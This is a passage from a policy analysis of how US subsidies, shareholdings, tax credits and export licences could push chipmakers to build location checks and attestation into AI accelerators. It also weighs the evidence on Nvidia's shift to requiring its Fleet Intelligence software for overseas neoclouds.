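If Intel breaks these rules, Commerce may be able to recover some or all of the award. Under the limit on expansion, a company that takes money for a plant in Arizona has to restrict what it does in China. This is a useful precedent for requiring governance features, which would also affect business outside the subsidised factory.

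### Most of the money goes to companies that don't design the chips

Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so a factory subsidy gives the government almost no leverage over them. Intel both designs and manufactures chips, so Commerce could in principle have asked it to build a governance feature into its own AI accelerators. But Intel sells far fewer of these than Nvidia or AMD.

The Department of Commerce also has CHIPS Act money for research, and some of it goes to designers. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for $874m. One of them, Extropic, would receive up to $75m to develop an unconventional AI processor. Another, OBSIDIA, would receive up to $34m for equipment that identifies counterfeit or malicious components without damaging them. OBSIDIA's award is the closest of these to funding a governance feature, and its maximum is about eight times the 2024 philanthropic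 round for tamper-proof chip designs.

These awards were not final when Commerce announced them, so it could still add conditions. It could ask Extropic to include a signing key in its processor while the design is easy to change. That would set a precedent, but it would not affect the chips that smugglers buy today.

### Working through the foundry or packager

A foundry can't add a function that the designer left out, but it can make an existing function more trustworthy. Suppose Commerce made the following steps a condition of an award to a packaging plant:

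1. While testing each finished chip, the plant has the chip generate a secret key and read out the matching public key.
2. The plant records the public key with the chip's serial number and sends the record to a register that Commerce controls.
3. An inspector later asks the chip to sign a random number and checks the signature against the register.

This would give the regulator a list of genuine chips that is independent of the designer. The list would be particularly useful for chips like Google's, because a treaty verifier could not rely on Google to vouch for its own hardware. But the chip must already contain the circuitry for a key. One plant's register also would not cover chips from other plants, and most packaging for advanced AI chips is done in Asia.

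A stricter condition could require a foundry to refuse any design that lacks a certified feature. TSMC's Arizona plant now makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the condition would cover relevant products. But TSMC would have little reason to accept it. In the earlier example, making the vendor's exports costs $30bn a year, part of which goes to the foundry, so a $6.6bn award would be poor compensation for angering a few customers of that size. If the condition applied only in Arizona, Nvidia could move the work back to Taiwan.

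BIS could impose the same requirement on every foundry that uses American technology, and a foundry could not avoid it by returning a grant. CHIPS money is better suited to paying for the secure equipment a packager would need than to forcing the packager to turn customers away.

### What the government got from Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted Intel's unpaid awards into a shareholding. The main terms are in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August:

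| Term | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| Size | Up to 433.3 million shares, which Intel described as 9.9% of the company |
| Price | $8.87bn, or $20.47 a share on average |
| Source of the money | $5.7bn of unpaid CHIPS Act grants, and $3.2bn for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government |
| Timing | Intel issued 274.6 million shares at closing. The other 158.7 million are in escrow until Secure Enclave payments arrive |
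| Warrant | Commerce may buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each, within five years, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51% |
| Votes | Commerce must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions |

The government put almost no new money into its Intel stake, because Intel had already won the awards. The government's shares, including those in escrow, were worth $27.1bn on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026).

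None of the published terms gives the government a say in Intel's products. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat and no "governance or information rights". Commerce can vote freely on proposals that would breach the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It might use that right in a dispute over a feature, but shareholders rarely vote on what goes into a chip's firmware.

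The warrant would be a better model. At December's share price of $62.54, it would give the government a paper gain of about $10.2bn if Intel gave up control of its foundry. Intel's other shareholders would bear that large penalty for one specific decision. Commerce could write a similar warrant for a chip designer that took public money, exercisable only if the company sold accelerators without an agreed feature after, say, 2029. The penalty would grow with the company's share price, so it would be less likely than a fixed fine to become trivial. But the designer would have to agree to it, and a company as rich as Nvidia would want a great deal in return.

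### Later stakes in chip companies

Commerce has since made shares a normal part of its CHIPS Act research awards:

| Date | Recipients | Award | Government's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | xLight, which develops lasers for chipmaking | Up to $150m | Size not announced |
| May 2026 | Nine quantum computing companies, including IBM and GlobalFoundries | $2.01bn | Minority stakes |
| July 2026 | GlobalFoundries and six others | Up to $874m | About 1% of GlobalFoundries, and minority stakes |
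| October 2026 | Four developers of power chips and materials | Up to $389m | Minority stakes without votes |

The figures come from Inquisitr's *Trump Administration Takes $150M Stake in Laser Startup xLight* (2025), the Department of Commerce (2026), Manufacturing Dive, GlobalFoundries (2026), the July announcement and ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Plans $389M CHIPS R&D Awards for Power Chips*. They describe letters of intent, so the final sums may differ. Reports also differ on the size of the government's stake in GlobalFoundries. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* reports that Commerce will take about 4% under a further agreement tied to two new factories, while CBS News gives roughly 2%.

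The federal government had stakes in 41 companies by December 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the chip companies among them is a major designer of AI accelerators.

President Trump has considered taking a government stake in Nvidia. He told CNBC on 23 November that he "would have loved" one but did not want to be sued, and a week later Semafor reported that he had raised the idea privately. Nvidia has no unpaid CHIPS grants to convert into shares (The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*), so the government would have to buy the shares or obtain them some other way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a stake in August 2025 because, he said, Nvidia didn't need financial support (Quartz's *Scott Bessent rules out a U.S. stake in Nvidia after Intel deal*).

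### Would a shareholder get the feature built?

A different kind of share could give the government more power. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" that lets it veto some of the company's decisions. A golden share in a chip designer could let officials block the removal of attestation from the next generation of chips. A veto is much less useful for getting a company to design something new, because it cannot force the company to act.

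Officials also have influence over chipmakers that isn't written into any contract. During the Intel negotiations, a Commerce official told Intel that its board should consider the "benefits of having a friend in this administration", according to board minutes quoted in a shareholder's lawsuit. A year later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved Intel's plan to sell $20bn of new shares after Intel's chief executive called him, according to a Semafor report cited in Asianet Newsable's *US Government Reportedly Won't Participate In INTC's First Stock Sale Since 1971*. Intel's published terms did not give Lutnick a right to approve the sale.

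A president could use the same pressure to ask for a location check. But he would hardly need shares for that, since Nvidia depends on his administration for export licences. The pressure would also end with the administration.

Critics worry that a government with shares in Nvidia would regulate it less strictly. International Business Times UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) notes that the government would be an investor in a company whose foreign sales it restricts. Trump himself owns Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside managers make the investment decisions.

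The earlier example suggests how strong the conflict would be. If distrust of a feature reduced the vendor's exports by 5%, its profit would fall by $3.5bn a year. The government would lose up to $735m a year in corporate tax at the 21% rate, whether or not it owned shares. With a 10% stake, it would also lose $277m a year, its share of the fall in after-tax profit. The stake would therefore increase the government's existing financial interest by a little over a third.

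I still expect the shares to matter more than the tax, because their price is public. Commerce has defended the Intel deal partly by pointing to the gain for taxpayers, and the holding has lost 56% of its value since its peak in June. An official who proposed a feature that foreign customers disliked might have to explain the next fall in the share price. As a shareholder, the government would also share the profit on smuggled chips.

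Foreign customers might react badly to the shareholding itself. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and warned investors that government ownership could bring new restrictions abroad. A buyer in Jakarta who was willing to believe that Nvidia's location check only checked location might be less sure if the US government owned part of Nvidia.

### The manufacturing tax credit

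Chip designers have more to gain from a change in the tax credit. The credit is currently for companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, and construction must begin by 31 December 2026.

As of 26 November 2026, Congress had not extended the credit. Mike Crapo and Ron Wyden, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, reaffirmed their support for an extension in August. Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) suggests that lawmakers could attach an extension to a government funding bill, which they need by 11 December. It also warns that there is little urgency, because Congress often lets tax provisions expire and then revives them retroactively. A simple extension would be easier to pass than one that changed the credit.

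In a letter announced in May 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other groups asked Congress to extend the semiconductor tax credit and widen it to cover chip design (*Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). The STAR Act, a bill House members introduced in early 2025, would do both. It would help companies such as AMD and Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US introduces act to add tax credits for chip designers*.

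Manufacturers care more about the extension. SEMI, another trade association, organised its own letter in May with 23 signatories, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel but not Nvidia or AMD. The signatories asked for the credit to last longer and to cover materials, chemicals and design software. They might resist a governance condition if it threatened to delay the bill.

Attaching a condition to the extension would also come too late for many factories. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that a company can meet the deadline by doing significant physical work or by spending 5% of the total cost. A company planning a $20bn factory could spend $1bn this month and secure a credit of up to $7bn if it kept the project going. Treasury rules allow up to ten years to finish, according to the Cato Institute. Foundries that have met the deadline will not need the extension for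 their current projects, so they could ignore any condition attached to it.

A design credit has no such problem, because designers don't have it yet.

### What a design credit would be worth

Suppose the vendor in the earlier example spends $10bn a year on chip design that qualifies for a credit. This figure is hypothetical, and the true one would depend on how Congress defined design. The table compares three ways of tying the credit to a feature that costs $100m to develop. The last column shows the share of exports the vendor could lose to distrust in the first year and still gain financially from adding the feature.

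| Rule | Value of building the feature, per year | Exports the vendor could afford to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 25% credit, only for companies with the feature | $2.5bn | 3.4% |
| 35% credit, only for companies with the feature | $3.5bn | 4.9% |
| 25% credit for everyone, plus 5 points for the feature | $500m | 0.6% |

If the vendor expected to lose 1% of its exports, it would build the feature under either all-or-nothing rule but not for the bonus. If it expected to lose 5%, it would refuse all three. If it expected no loss of trust, it would accept any of them.

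The design credit is therefore one of the few payments large enough to offset both engineering costs and a loss of customers. It would be even more attractive to start-ups. At a 25% rate, a company that spends $50m on design would receive $12.5m, enough to cover a $10m feature. It would receive this in cash even if it made no profit.

The main argument against a design credit is its cost. The government would pay this vendor $2.5bn a year for a feature that costs $100m to develop, and most of the money would reward design work the vendor would have done anyway. The Cato Institute makes the same complaint about the existing credit, citing an analysis which found that 65% of the grant money it could match to projects went to ones announced before the act became law. Cato estimates that making the existing credit permanent could cost between $125bn and $325bn over ten years, not counting any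 design credit.

Creating a design credit just to obtain a location check would be hard to justify, especially since the Chip Security Act may soon require something similar. But if Congress passes a design credit anyway, adding a condition would cost the public almost nothing. The condition should require something the Act leaves out, such as tamper-resistant metering, and should cover chips sold in the United States as well as exports.

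The bonus version would probably be the easiest to pass. Lawmakers are considering a film credit that works this way, with a 20% base rate and five extra points for each of several kinds of production. A bonus also avoids the risk that Nvidia gives up the whole credit and ships chips without the feature. Over three years of design work, the five-point bonus would pay the vendor $1.5bn, three times the $500m assumed in the previous section for a tamper-resistant meter. A designer would need the credit to last that long, so a one-year extension would give it no reason to start.

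### Changing the terms after an award

Commerce usually can't add a duty to a signed award without the recipient's consent, but it can offer something in exchange. It has rewritten two large awards this way. For Intel, it dropped the construction milestones, a claim on a share of the project's cash flow and most workforce requirements. In October 2026 it let GlobalFoundries redirect up to $955m of its $1.5bn award, and the company agreed to raise its investment in its New York and Vermont sites to $5bn. A foundry that needed more time to finish a plant might accept a key register in return for the delay.

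Intel's experience also suggests that conditions are easily dropped. Intel and the Biden administration signed the original terms on 25 November 2024, and nine months later most of them no longer applied. A company that accepted a condition to build governance features in 2027 could reasonably hope that the next administration would drop it.

### Whether Commerce may ask for something unrelated

An agency can attach only conditions that its statute allows, and the limits of the CHIPS Act are in dispute. The Biden administration asked applicants for large grants to plan childcare for their workers, which critics thought had little to do with making chips. The Trump administration has asked for shares in companies. Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size* cites a Fortune report that only one of the four agencies holding such stakes, the International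 Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own equity. The Commerce Department held 17 of the stakes.

An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026, arguing among other things that Commerce had no authority to demand the shares. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that the case moved to federal court in April and that in May the defendants asked the court to dismiss it. Commerce argues that the act gives the secretary discretion over funding terms, including the power to make such "transactions as may be necessary".

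If the court accepts that argument, Commerce could defend a governance condition fairly easily, because the security of American chips is closer to the act's purpose than share ownership is. A ruling for Paisner would make it harder to defend any condition that Congress didn't write. The court could also dismiss the case without deciding the question, for example by finding that a shareholder may not bring it.

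Congress could avoid the dispute by writing the condition into the law, as it did with the limits on China. That would be particularly sensible for a tax credit, because Commerce doesn't negotiate an agreement with each company.

### Checking compliance and getting the money back

The tax authorities could not judge whether a chip's meter resists tampering, so a company would need a certificate from another body, perhaps NIST, before claiming the credit. Because designers spend the money years before a chip goes on sale, the government could pay the credit as they spend it and recover it if the finished chip lacked the feature. It could also recover part of the credit if the company later removed the feature with a firmware update.

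Recovering money from an important company is politically difficult. The 2025 deal cancelled the government's right to take back the $2.2bn it had already paid Intel, and Intel received the remaining $5.7bn of its factory grants at once. Officials may fear that a large repayment would stop a company that depends on subsidies from building the factory they wanted, though a company that doesn't depend on them can afford to repay. Paying the bonus only after a laboratory has tested the chip would be safer for the government but less useful to a start-up that needs cash during design, so Congress might pay small companies before testing and Nvidia afterwards.

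## Which levers chipmakers have signalled they might accept

A lever that chipmakers fight may be dropped before it can work, so it matters which ones they would tolerate. In 2025, the industry's lobbyists helped get the GAIN AI Act removed from the defence bill. Nearly all the public evidence of what chipmakers would tolerate concerns Nvidia, whose position changed sharply on 30 November 2026.

### How much each kind of signal is worth

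A vendor that expects a rule may exaggerate the cost in the hope of softening it, and a vendor facing an angry Congress may promise more than it means to do. A signal therefore deserves more weight if it was expensive to give and would be hard to take back. There are four kinds, listed here from strongest to weakest:

1. Products shipped, and conditions that a vendor puts on its own sales. These cost money, customers notice them, and outsiders can often inspect them.
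2. Lobbying. A company lobbies for what it really wants, but outsiders see little of it. US lobbying reports name the bills a company worked on, not which side it took.
3. Public statements. These are cheap, and the company picks its words to suit customers, investors or lawmakers. Sworn testimony is worth more, and so is a promise to customers that would be embarrassing to break.
4. Private assurances. A company may be franker in private, but nobody can hold it to what it said, and outsiders have to rely on the memory of someone who was there.

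### The 2025 statement against kill switches

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia rejected built-in controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. It compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia published the statement in English and Chinese in August 2025, the week after the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

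Nvidia also explained what it would tolerate. When some people pointed to "find my phone" as a model for chips, it replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". By that test, a location check would be acceptable if it were software the customer chose to install, but not if it were fixed in the silicon. Tom's Hardware read the statement as a call to abandon hardware tracking as well as kill switches, but Nvidia discussed location checks only in the comparison with phones.

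Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) pointed out that this left Nvidia arguing mostly against something Congress had not proposed. The debate that week was about location tracking. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, confirmed that officials were discussing "software or physical changes" to chips for that purpose, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia did not endorse the bill.

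Even so, the statement is stronger evidence about kill switches than most corporate statements are. Nvidia made the promise in Chinese to customers it was trying to keep, and breaking it would confirm their government's suspicions.

### The campaign against the GAIN AI Act

Later in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led the lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks, the bill's sponsor, says Nvidia spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. The $5m figure comes from an opponent and is small, since the vendor in the earlier example earns that much export margin in under 40 minutes. The White House's support probably helped Nvidia more than the lobbyists did.

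The campaign is strong evidence that Nvidia will fight a rule about who gets its chips, but weak evidence of how it would respond to governance features, because the bill was mainly about the order in which chipmakers serve customers.

It is also a reason to rank lobbying above public statements. Nvidia said in its announcement of 30 November 2026 that it had always supported "first and best access" to leading chips for customers in the United States and allied countries. Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators that the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks asked how Huang could support this after calling the bill "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he didn't recall the remark, which he had made to reporters a year earlier, and didn't know the details of the bill.

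### Location software, from option to requirement

When Nvidia's location software became public in December 2025, the company presented it as a way for customers to manage their chips. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in, but would not say whether this could help against smuggling. The software was evidence that Nvidia could build a country-level check and was willing to sell chips alongside one. Because installation was optional, regulators could learn little from it about whether Nvidia would impose a check on unwilling customers.

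Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia privately assured him it could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements, but this is limited evidence that it would accept them. His account is unconfirmed, he is a cosponsor of the bill, and the conversation was about Nvidia's ability, which the software had largely established. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as having called software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Nobody outside the company knew whether it was willing, and Foster says he never asked why it didn't adopt tracking voluntarily.

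MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia about this in early October 2026. Infobae reports that the company avoided the question and replied that the diversion found so far was "a drop in the ocean" compared with China's existing computing capacity.

Eight weeks later Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the software, now called Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. It promised to apply the new Commerce Department rule on remote access worldwide and asked Congress to put that rule into law.

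The announcement came a week after the board reinstated Huang, who had resigned over the Megaspeed scandal, and a day before House committees were due to question him. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* calls it a major policy shift for Huang, who had long lobbied for light regulation of exports to China.

Nvidia's requirement is the strongest signal any chipmaker has given so far. No law obliged the company to impose it, and some customers may dislike it. Nvidia called the software optional in 2025 and now requires it of neoclouds that want its chips. The rest of its position is unchanged, and operators still install the software on their own servers. Press accounts differ on which neoclouds are covered. Business Standard refers to non-US neoclouds in general, whereas CBS News and the Hindustan Times report that only some overseas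 providers have to comply.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

NVIDIA described the system in a technical post in May 2026, when it made the service generally available:

1. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects. The agent can read the state of the machine but not change it.
2. The agent sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs and offers free of charge.
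3. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the agent also runs Nvidia's attestation check, daily or on demand.
4. The operator sees its chips on a dashboard, grouped by "compute zone", meaning machines that the operator enrolled in the same place. It can download a report, which it could presumably hand to an auditor.

What the system proves depends on the generation of the chip:

| Chips | What the system can show | How a dishonest operator could cheat |
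|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Readings from the operator's own server | Send invented readings for chips that are somewhere else |
| Blackwell, Vera Rubin | Nvidia made the chip, and its firmware is unaltered | Keep the chip in another country and relay its signature |
| Any chip still in its box, or never enrolled | Nothing | No need to cheat |

The gap in the Hopper row matters because prosecutors say the smuggling network they broke up in December 2025 dealt in H100s and H200s. The H100 has the keys and signing function it would need, so Nvidia could probably close the gap with software.

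Location is the least documented part of the service. Nvidia's technical post explains attestation in some detail but not how the service locates a chip. EconoTimes reports that it uses readings from the server and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not explained how it will check geography during audits. If the dashboard shows the location the operator entered, the system only records the operator's claim. If Nvidia's servers time the replies, the system is a form of ping-based location verification, though it matters a great deal which replies they time.

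Suppose an operator has an ordinary server in Kuala Lumpur and its GPUs in Shenzhen. The server runs the agent and answers Nvidia's timing checks quickly because it is in Malaysia. Once a day Nvidia asks for a signed statement, and the server forwards the request to Shenzhen and passes the signature back. Both checks succeed unless Nvidia also times the signed reply. To show that it does, Nvidia would have to publish its method or let an outside laboratory test it.

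Fleet Intelligence can't stop a smuggled chip from working either. When first presenting the software, Nvidia stressed that it only observes, and 3DTested's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that Nvidia could at most use the data to work out how a chip reached China. The software should still help against an operator that resells a few hundred servers on the side and doesn't want to build a relay, because those servers would disappear from the dashboard.

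### What Nvidia has left unsaid

Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what will happen to a customer that fails to comply. Several things that decide whether the policy catches anyone are therefore open:

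- whether Nvidia will stop supplying a neocloud whose chips disappear from the service
- whether it will alert BIS when this happens, or leave BIS to discover it in an audit
- whether the requirement covers chips that a neocloud bought before November, or bought through a server maker such as Dell.

The phrase "for BIS audits" suggests that the operator produces its evidence when officials ask for it. If Nvidia does nothing between audits, a smuggler could disappear before the next one.

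The requirement also covers only neoclouds, whereas most of the known smuggling cases involve front companies, distributors and false shipping papers. Megaspeed was a neocloud, so the policy would have covered the customer that caused the scandal. But Megaspeed imported more than $4.6bn of Nvidia hardware, or about 184,000 chips at the earlier example's price of $25,000 each. Fleet Intelligence covers only about 100,000 chips worldwide, and some of those presumably belong to American companies such as Lambda, a cloud provider that tested the service early.

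It is also somewhat unclear who inside Nvidia would enforce the policy. According to The Korea Times, Huang told House members that general counsel Tim Teter was responsible for export compliance, but Teter told them the next day that he was not. The day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia had announced a new post of chief compliance officer, reporting to the chief executive and the board, but it was still considering candidates.

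### Huang's testimony on 3 December

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee under oath that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In November 2025, he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". When senators read this back to him, he answered that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). After this admission, Nvidia can no longer oppose levers such as location checks by arguing that there is no smuggling to prevent.

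Huang also described Fleet Intelligence as a technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling". Nvidia had declined to describe it that way to Reuters a year earlier.

KIOS reports Huang's most useful remark about levers, that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government have to work in partnership. He was welcoming government involvement in general terms, but the remark also gives Nvidia a defence against penalties for diverted chips, since it can argue that it shouldn't be held solely responsible for smuggling it can't stop alone. According to Sözcü's *Çip kaçakçılığından evlilik dışı ilişkiye! Nvidia CEO'su 11 saat sorgulandı*, Huang added that the US government sets the policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply fully, whatever the policy turns out to be. Nvidia could mean this sincerely and still lobby hard over the policy.

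### AMD, Intel and Broadcom

The evidence for the other American designers is indirect. AMD, Intel and Broadcom belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which opposed the Chip Security Act and questioned whether its requirements were feasible. Nvidia is also a member, yet eight months later it imposed similar requirements on its own customers, so membership is a poor guide to what a company would accept. It is unclear whether AMD, Intel or Broadcom has taken its own position on location checks.

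What they have done gives some hints:

- AMD obtained licences to sell its MI325X chip to China under the same policy as Nvidia's H200. It also helped to launch Caliptra, the open chip-identity design. So AMD has accepted both demanding licence terms and shared attestation technology.
- Intel accepted limits on its expansion in China in return for CHIPS Act money. It has also sold a form of licensing, called Intel On Demand, in which customers with certain server processors pay to switch on extra functions. This is much milder than an operating licence, because the processor keeps working without it.
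- Broadcom mostly works on other companies' designs, so the view of a customer such as Google probably matters more than Broadcom's.

AMD's response to Nvidia's announcement would be particularly informative. If AMD doesn't ask overseas neoclouds for something equivalent, it can present itself as an alternative to those that dislike Fleet Intelligence. If it does, moving first will have carried little risk.

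### Every lever against the evidence

The table lists the strongest available signal for each lever. Vendors may still have views on levers marked "No clear signal", since they may have lobbied on them without attracting attention. The last row is a feature that Congress might one day require by law, listed separately because vendors have reacted to it differently.

| Lever | Signal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
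| Export licences that require location checks | Accepted in words | Nvidia will have some customers verify locations for BIS audits. Nvidia and AMD have accepted licences with other demanding terms |
| Legal requirement on all exported chips | Opposed | Trade associations fought the Chip Security Act. Huang now promises to comply with whatever becomes law |
| Conditions in large foreign deals | Accepted in practice, but the terms are secret | Nvidia supplies Humain, the Saudi buyer, under unpublished security and reporting requirements |
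| Requirements set by buyers | Accepted in practice for attestation | Nvidia and AMD worked on shared identity standards that cloud customers wanted |
| Approved hardware for large data centres | No clear signal | |
| Penalties for diverted chips, with safe harbours | No clear signal | Huang's remark about smuggling leans against penalties and would suit a safe harbour |
| Payment for the cost | No clear signal | |
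| Conditions on CHIPS Act awards, tax credits and shareholdings | Accepted in practice, for unrelated conditions | Intel accepted limits in China and a government stake. The industry wants a design credit and has not offered a feature in return |
| Legal requirement for operating licences or kill switches | Opposed | Nvidia's 2025 statement |

No vendor has clearly accepted a lever that would require new silicon. Every lever marked as accepted in practice either uses functions the chips already have or doesn't involve the chips.

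### Do vendors accept only what they control?

Judging by this record, chipmakers seem to accept software they control and resist rules they don't. Nvidia wrote Fleet Intelligence, runs the service, decides which customers must use it and can change the terms at any time. It fought the GAIN AI Act, and it rejects kill switches that someone else could operate. Its trade association opposed a legal requirement to do roughly what Nvidia now does voluntarily.

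Nvidia's response to the remote-access rule is the clearest counterexample. BIS wrote the rule, which limits whom Nvidia's customers can serve. Lawyers doubt that BIS had the authority to issue it, so if Nvidia had wanted to get rid of the rule, it could have waited for a court challenge. Instead, it promised to apply the rule everywhere and asked Congress to remove the doubt about BIS's authority. Nvidia was under great political pressure when it made that request, but a company that cared mainly about control could have complied without supporting the legislation.

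Nvidia's earlier conduct also suggests that it cares less about users' control than its 2025 statement implied. In 2021 it released a gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia did this so that more cards would go to gamers. It told buyers about the limit but gave them no way to turn it off. The limit was weak, since within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed it.

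Concern about sales explains more of these positions than concern about control does. The GAIN AI Act threatened sales to China that Nvidia still hoped to make, and kill switches would frighten customers everywhere. The mining limit protected Nvidia's relationship with its main customers for gaming cards, and accepting the remote-access rule protects its access to licences. On this view, a vendor would accept even a check run by someone else if refusing would lose it more sales than accepting.

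The two explanations lead to different predictions about the rule that Commerce would have to write under the Chip Security Act. If Nvidia cares most about control, it will press Commerce to accept Fleet Intelligence as it stands and resist landmark servers owned by the government or a neutral company. If it cares most about sales, it will accept such servers in return for faster licences. Nvidia may not get to choose. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, asked at the hearing whether companies could hold such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

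### Why Nvidia moved when it did

Nvidia had working location software for a year before requiring anyone to use it. The Chip Security Act was before Congress that whole time, so a pending bill was not enough to make Nvidia do so. Then, within three weeks, the bill's prospects improved, BIS released its remote-access rule, and the scandal brought Huang before Congress. The dates alone don't show how much each of these influenced Nvidia's decision, but the details of its announcement help.

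Nvidia's requirement covers only neoclouds, while the expected Chip Security Act would cover every advanced chip that leaves the country, so the requirement is not a trial run for the law. But Nvidia may have wanted a system in place before Commerce decides what counts as compliance. Eastland describes the bill as calling for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", and Fleet Intelligence is very close to the latter.

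**The licence threat** fits the form of Nvidia's announcement best. Nvidia mentioned BIS audits and chose neoclouds, whose rentals to Chinese customers can now trigger a licence requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports a similar motive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia. Its sales chief, Richard Rudometkin, said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. He is only one reseller, but he has honest customers in one of the five newly controlled countries and sees the software as a way to get them chips.

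**Reputation.** The scandal explains why Nvidia announced the policy the day before Huang's first interview in Congress. The lack of a start date or penalties also fits a company in a hurry. Nvidia had a lot to protect, because its shares fell by more than 9% between Huang's reinstatement and the Senate hearing, though investors may also have been reacting to the bills.

Nvidia also had much less to lose in China by changing its position. In August 2025 it was trying to revive sales there, and a compulsory location check would have offended the Chinese regulator. By November 2026 it had stopped shipping the H200 to China and told investors to expect no revenue from the country, though it still sold $2.4bn of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October.

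Reputation probably decided when Nvidia acted, and the licence threat probably decided what it announced. The influence of the statute is harder to see. Several things that should happen soon would test this:

- Comments on the remote-access rule are due by 19 January 2027. If Nvidia asks BIS to require location software from every vendor, it is thinking about licences and about AMD.
- If the licence threat matters most, neoclouds in Malaysia and Singapore should install the software well before those in Germany or Japan, which seldom need a licence.
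- If Nvidia acted for its reputation, the number of chips covered should stall once the hearings stop. The House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to appear on 9 December, so they have not stopped yet.
- Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. Senators could ask whether his department requested the policy. The session is closed, but lawmakers have described other closed sessions to reporters.

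If the defence bill passes this month with the timetable of the June amendment, the Commerce Department will not have to require anything until December 2027. For a year, Nvidia's own policy would then be stricter on customers than the law. The most informative event in that year would be a large neocloud refusing to install Fleet Intelligence, because Nvidia would have to choose between enforcing its policy and keeping the sale.
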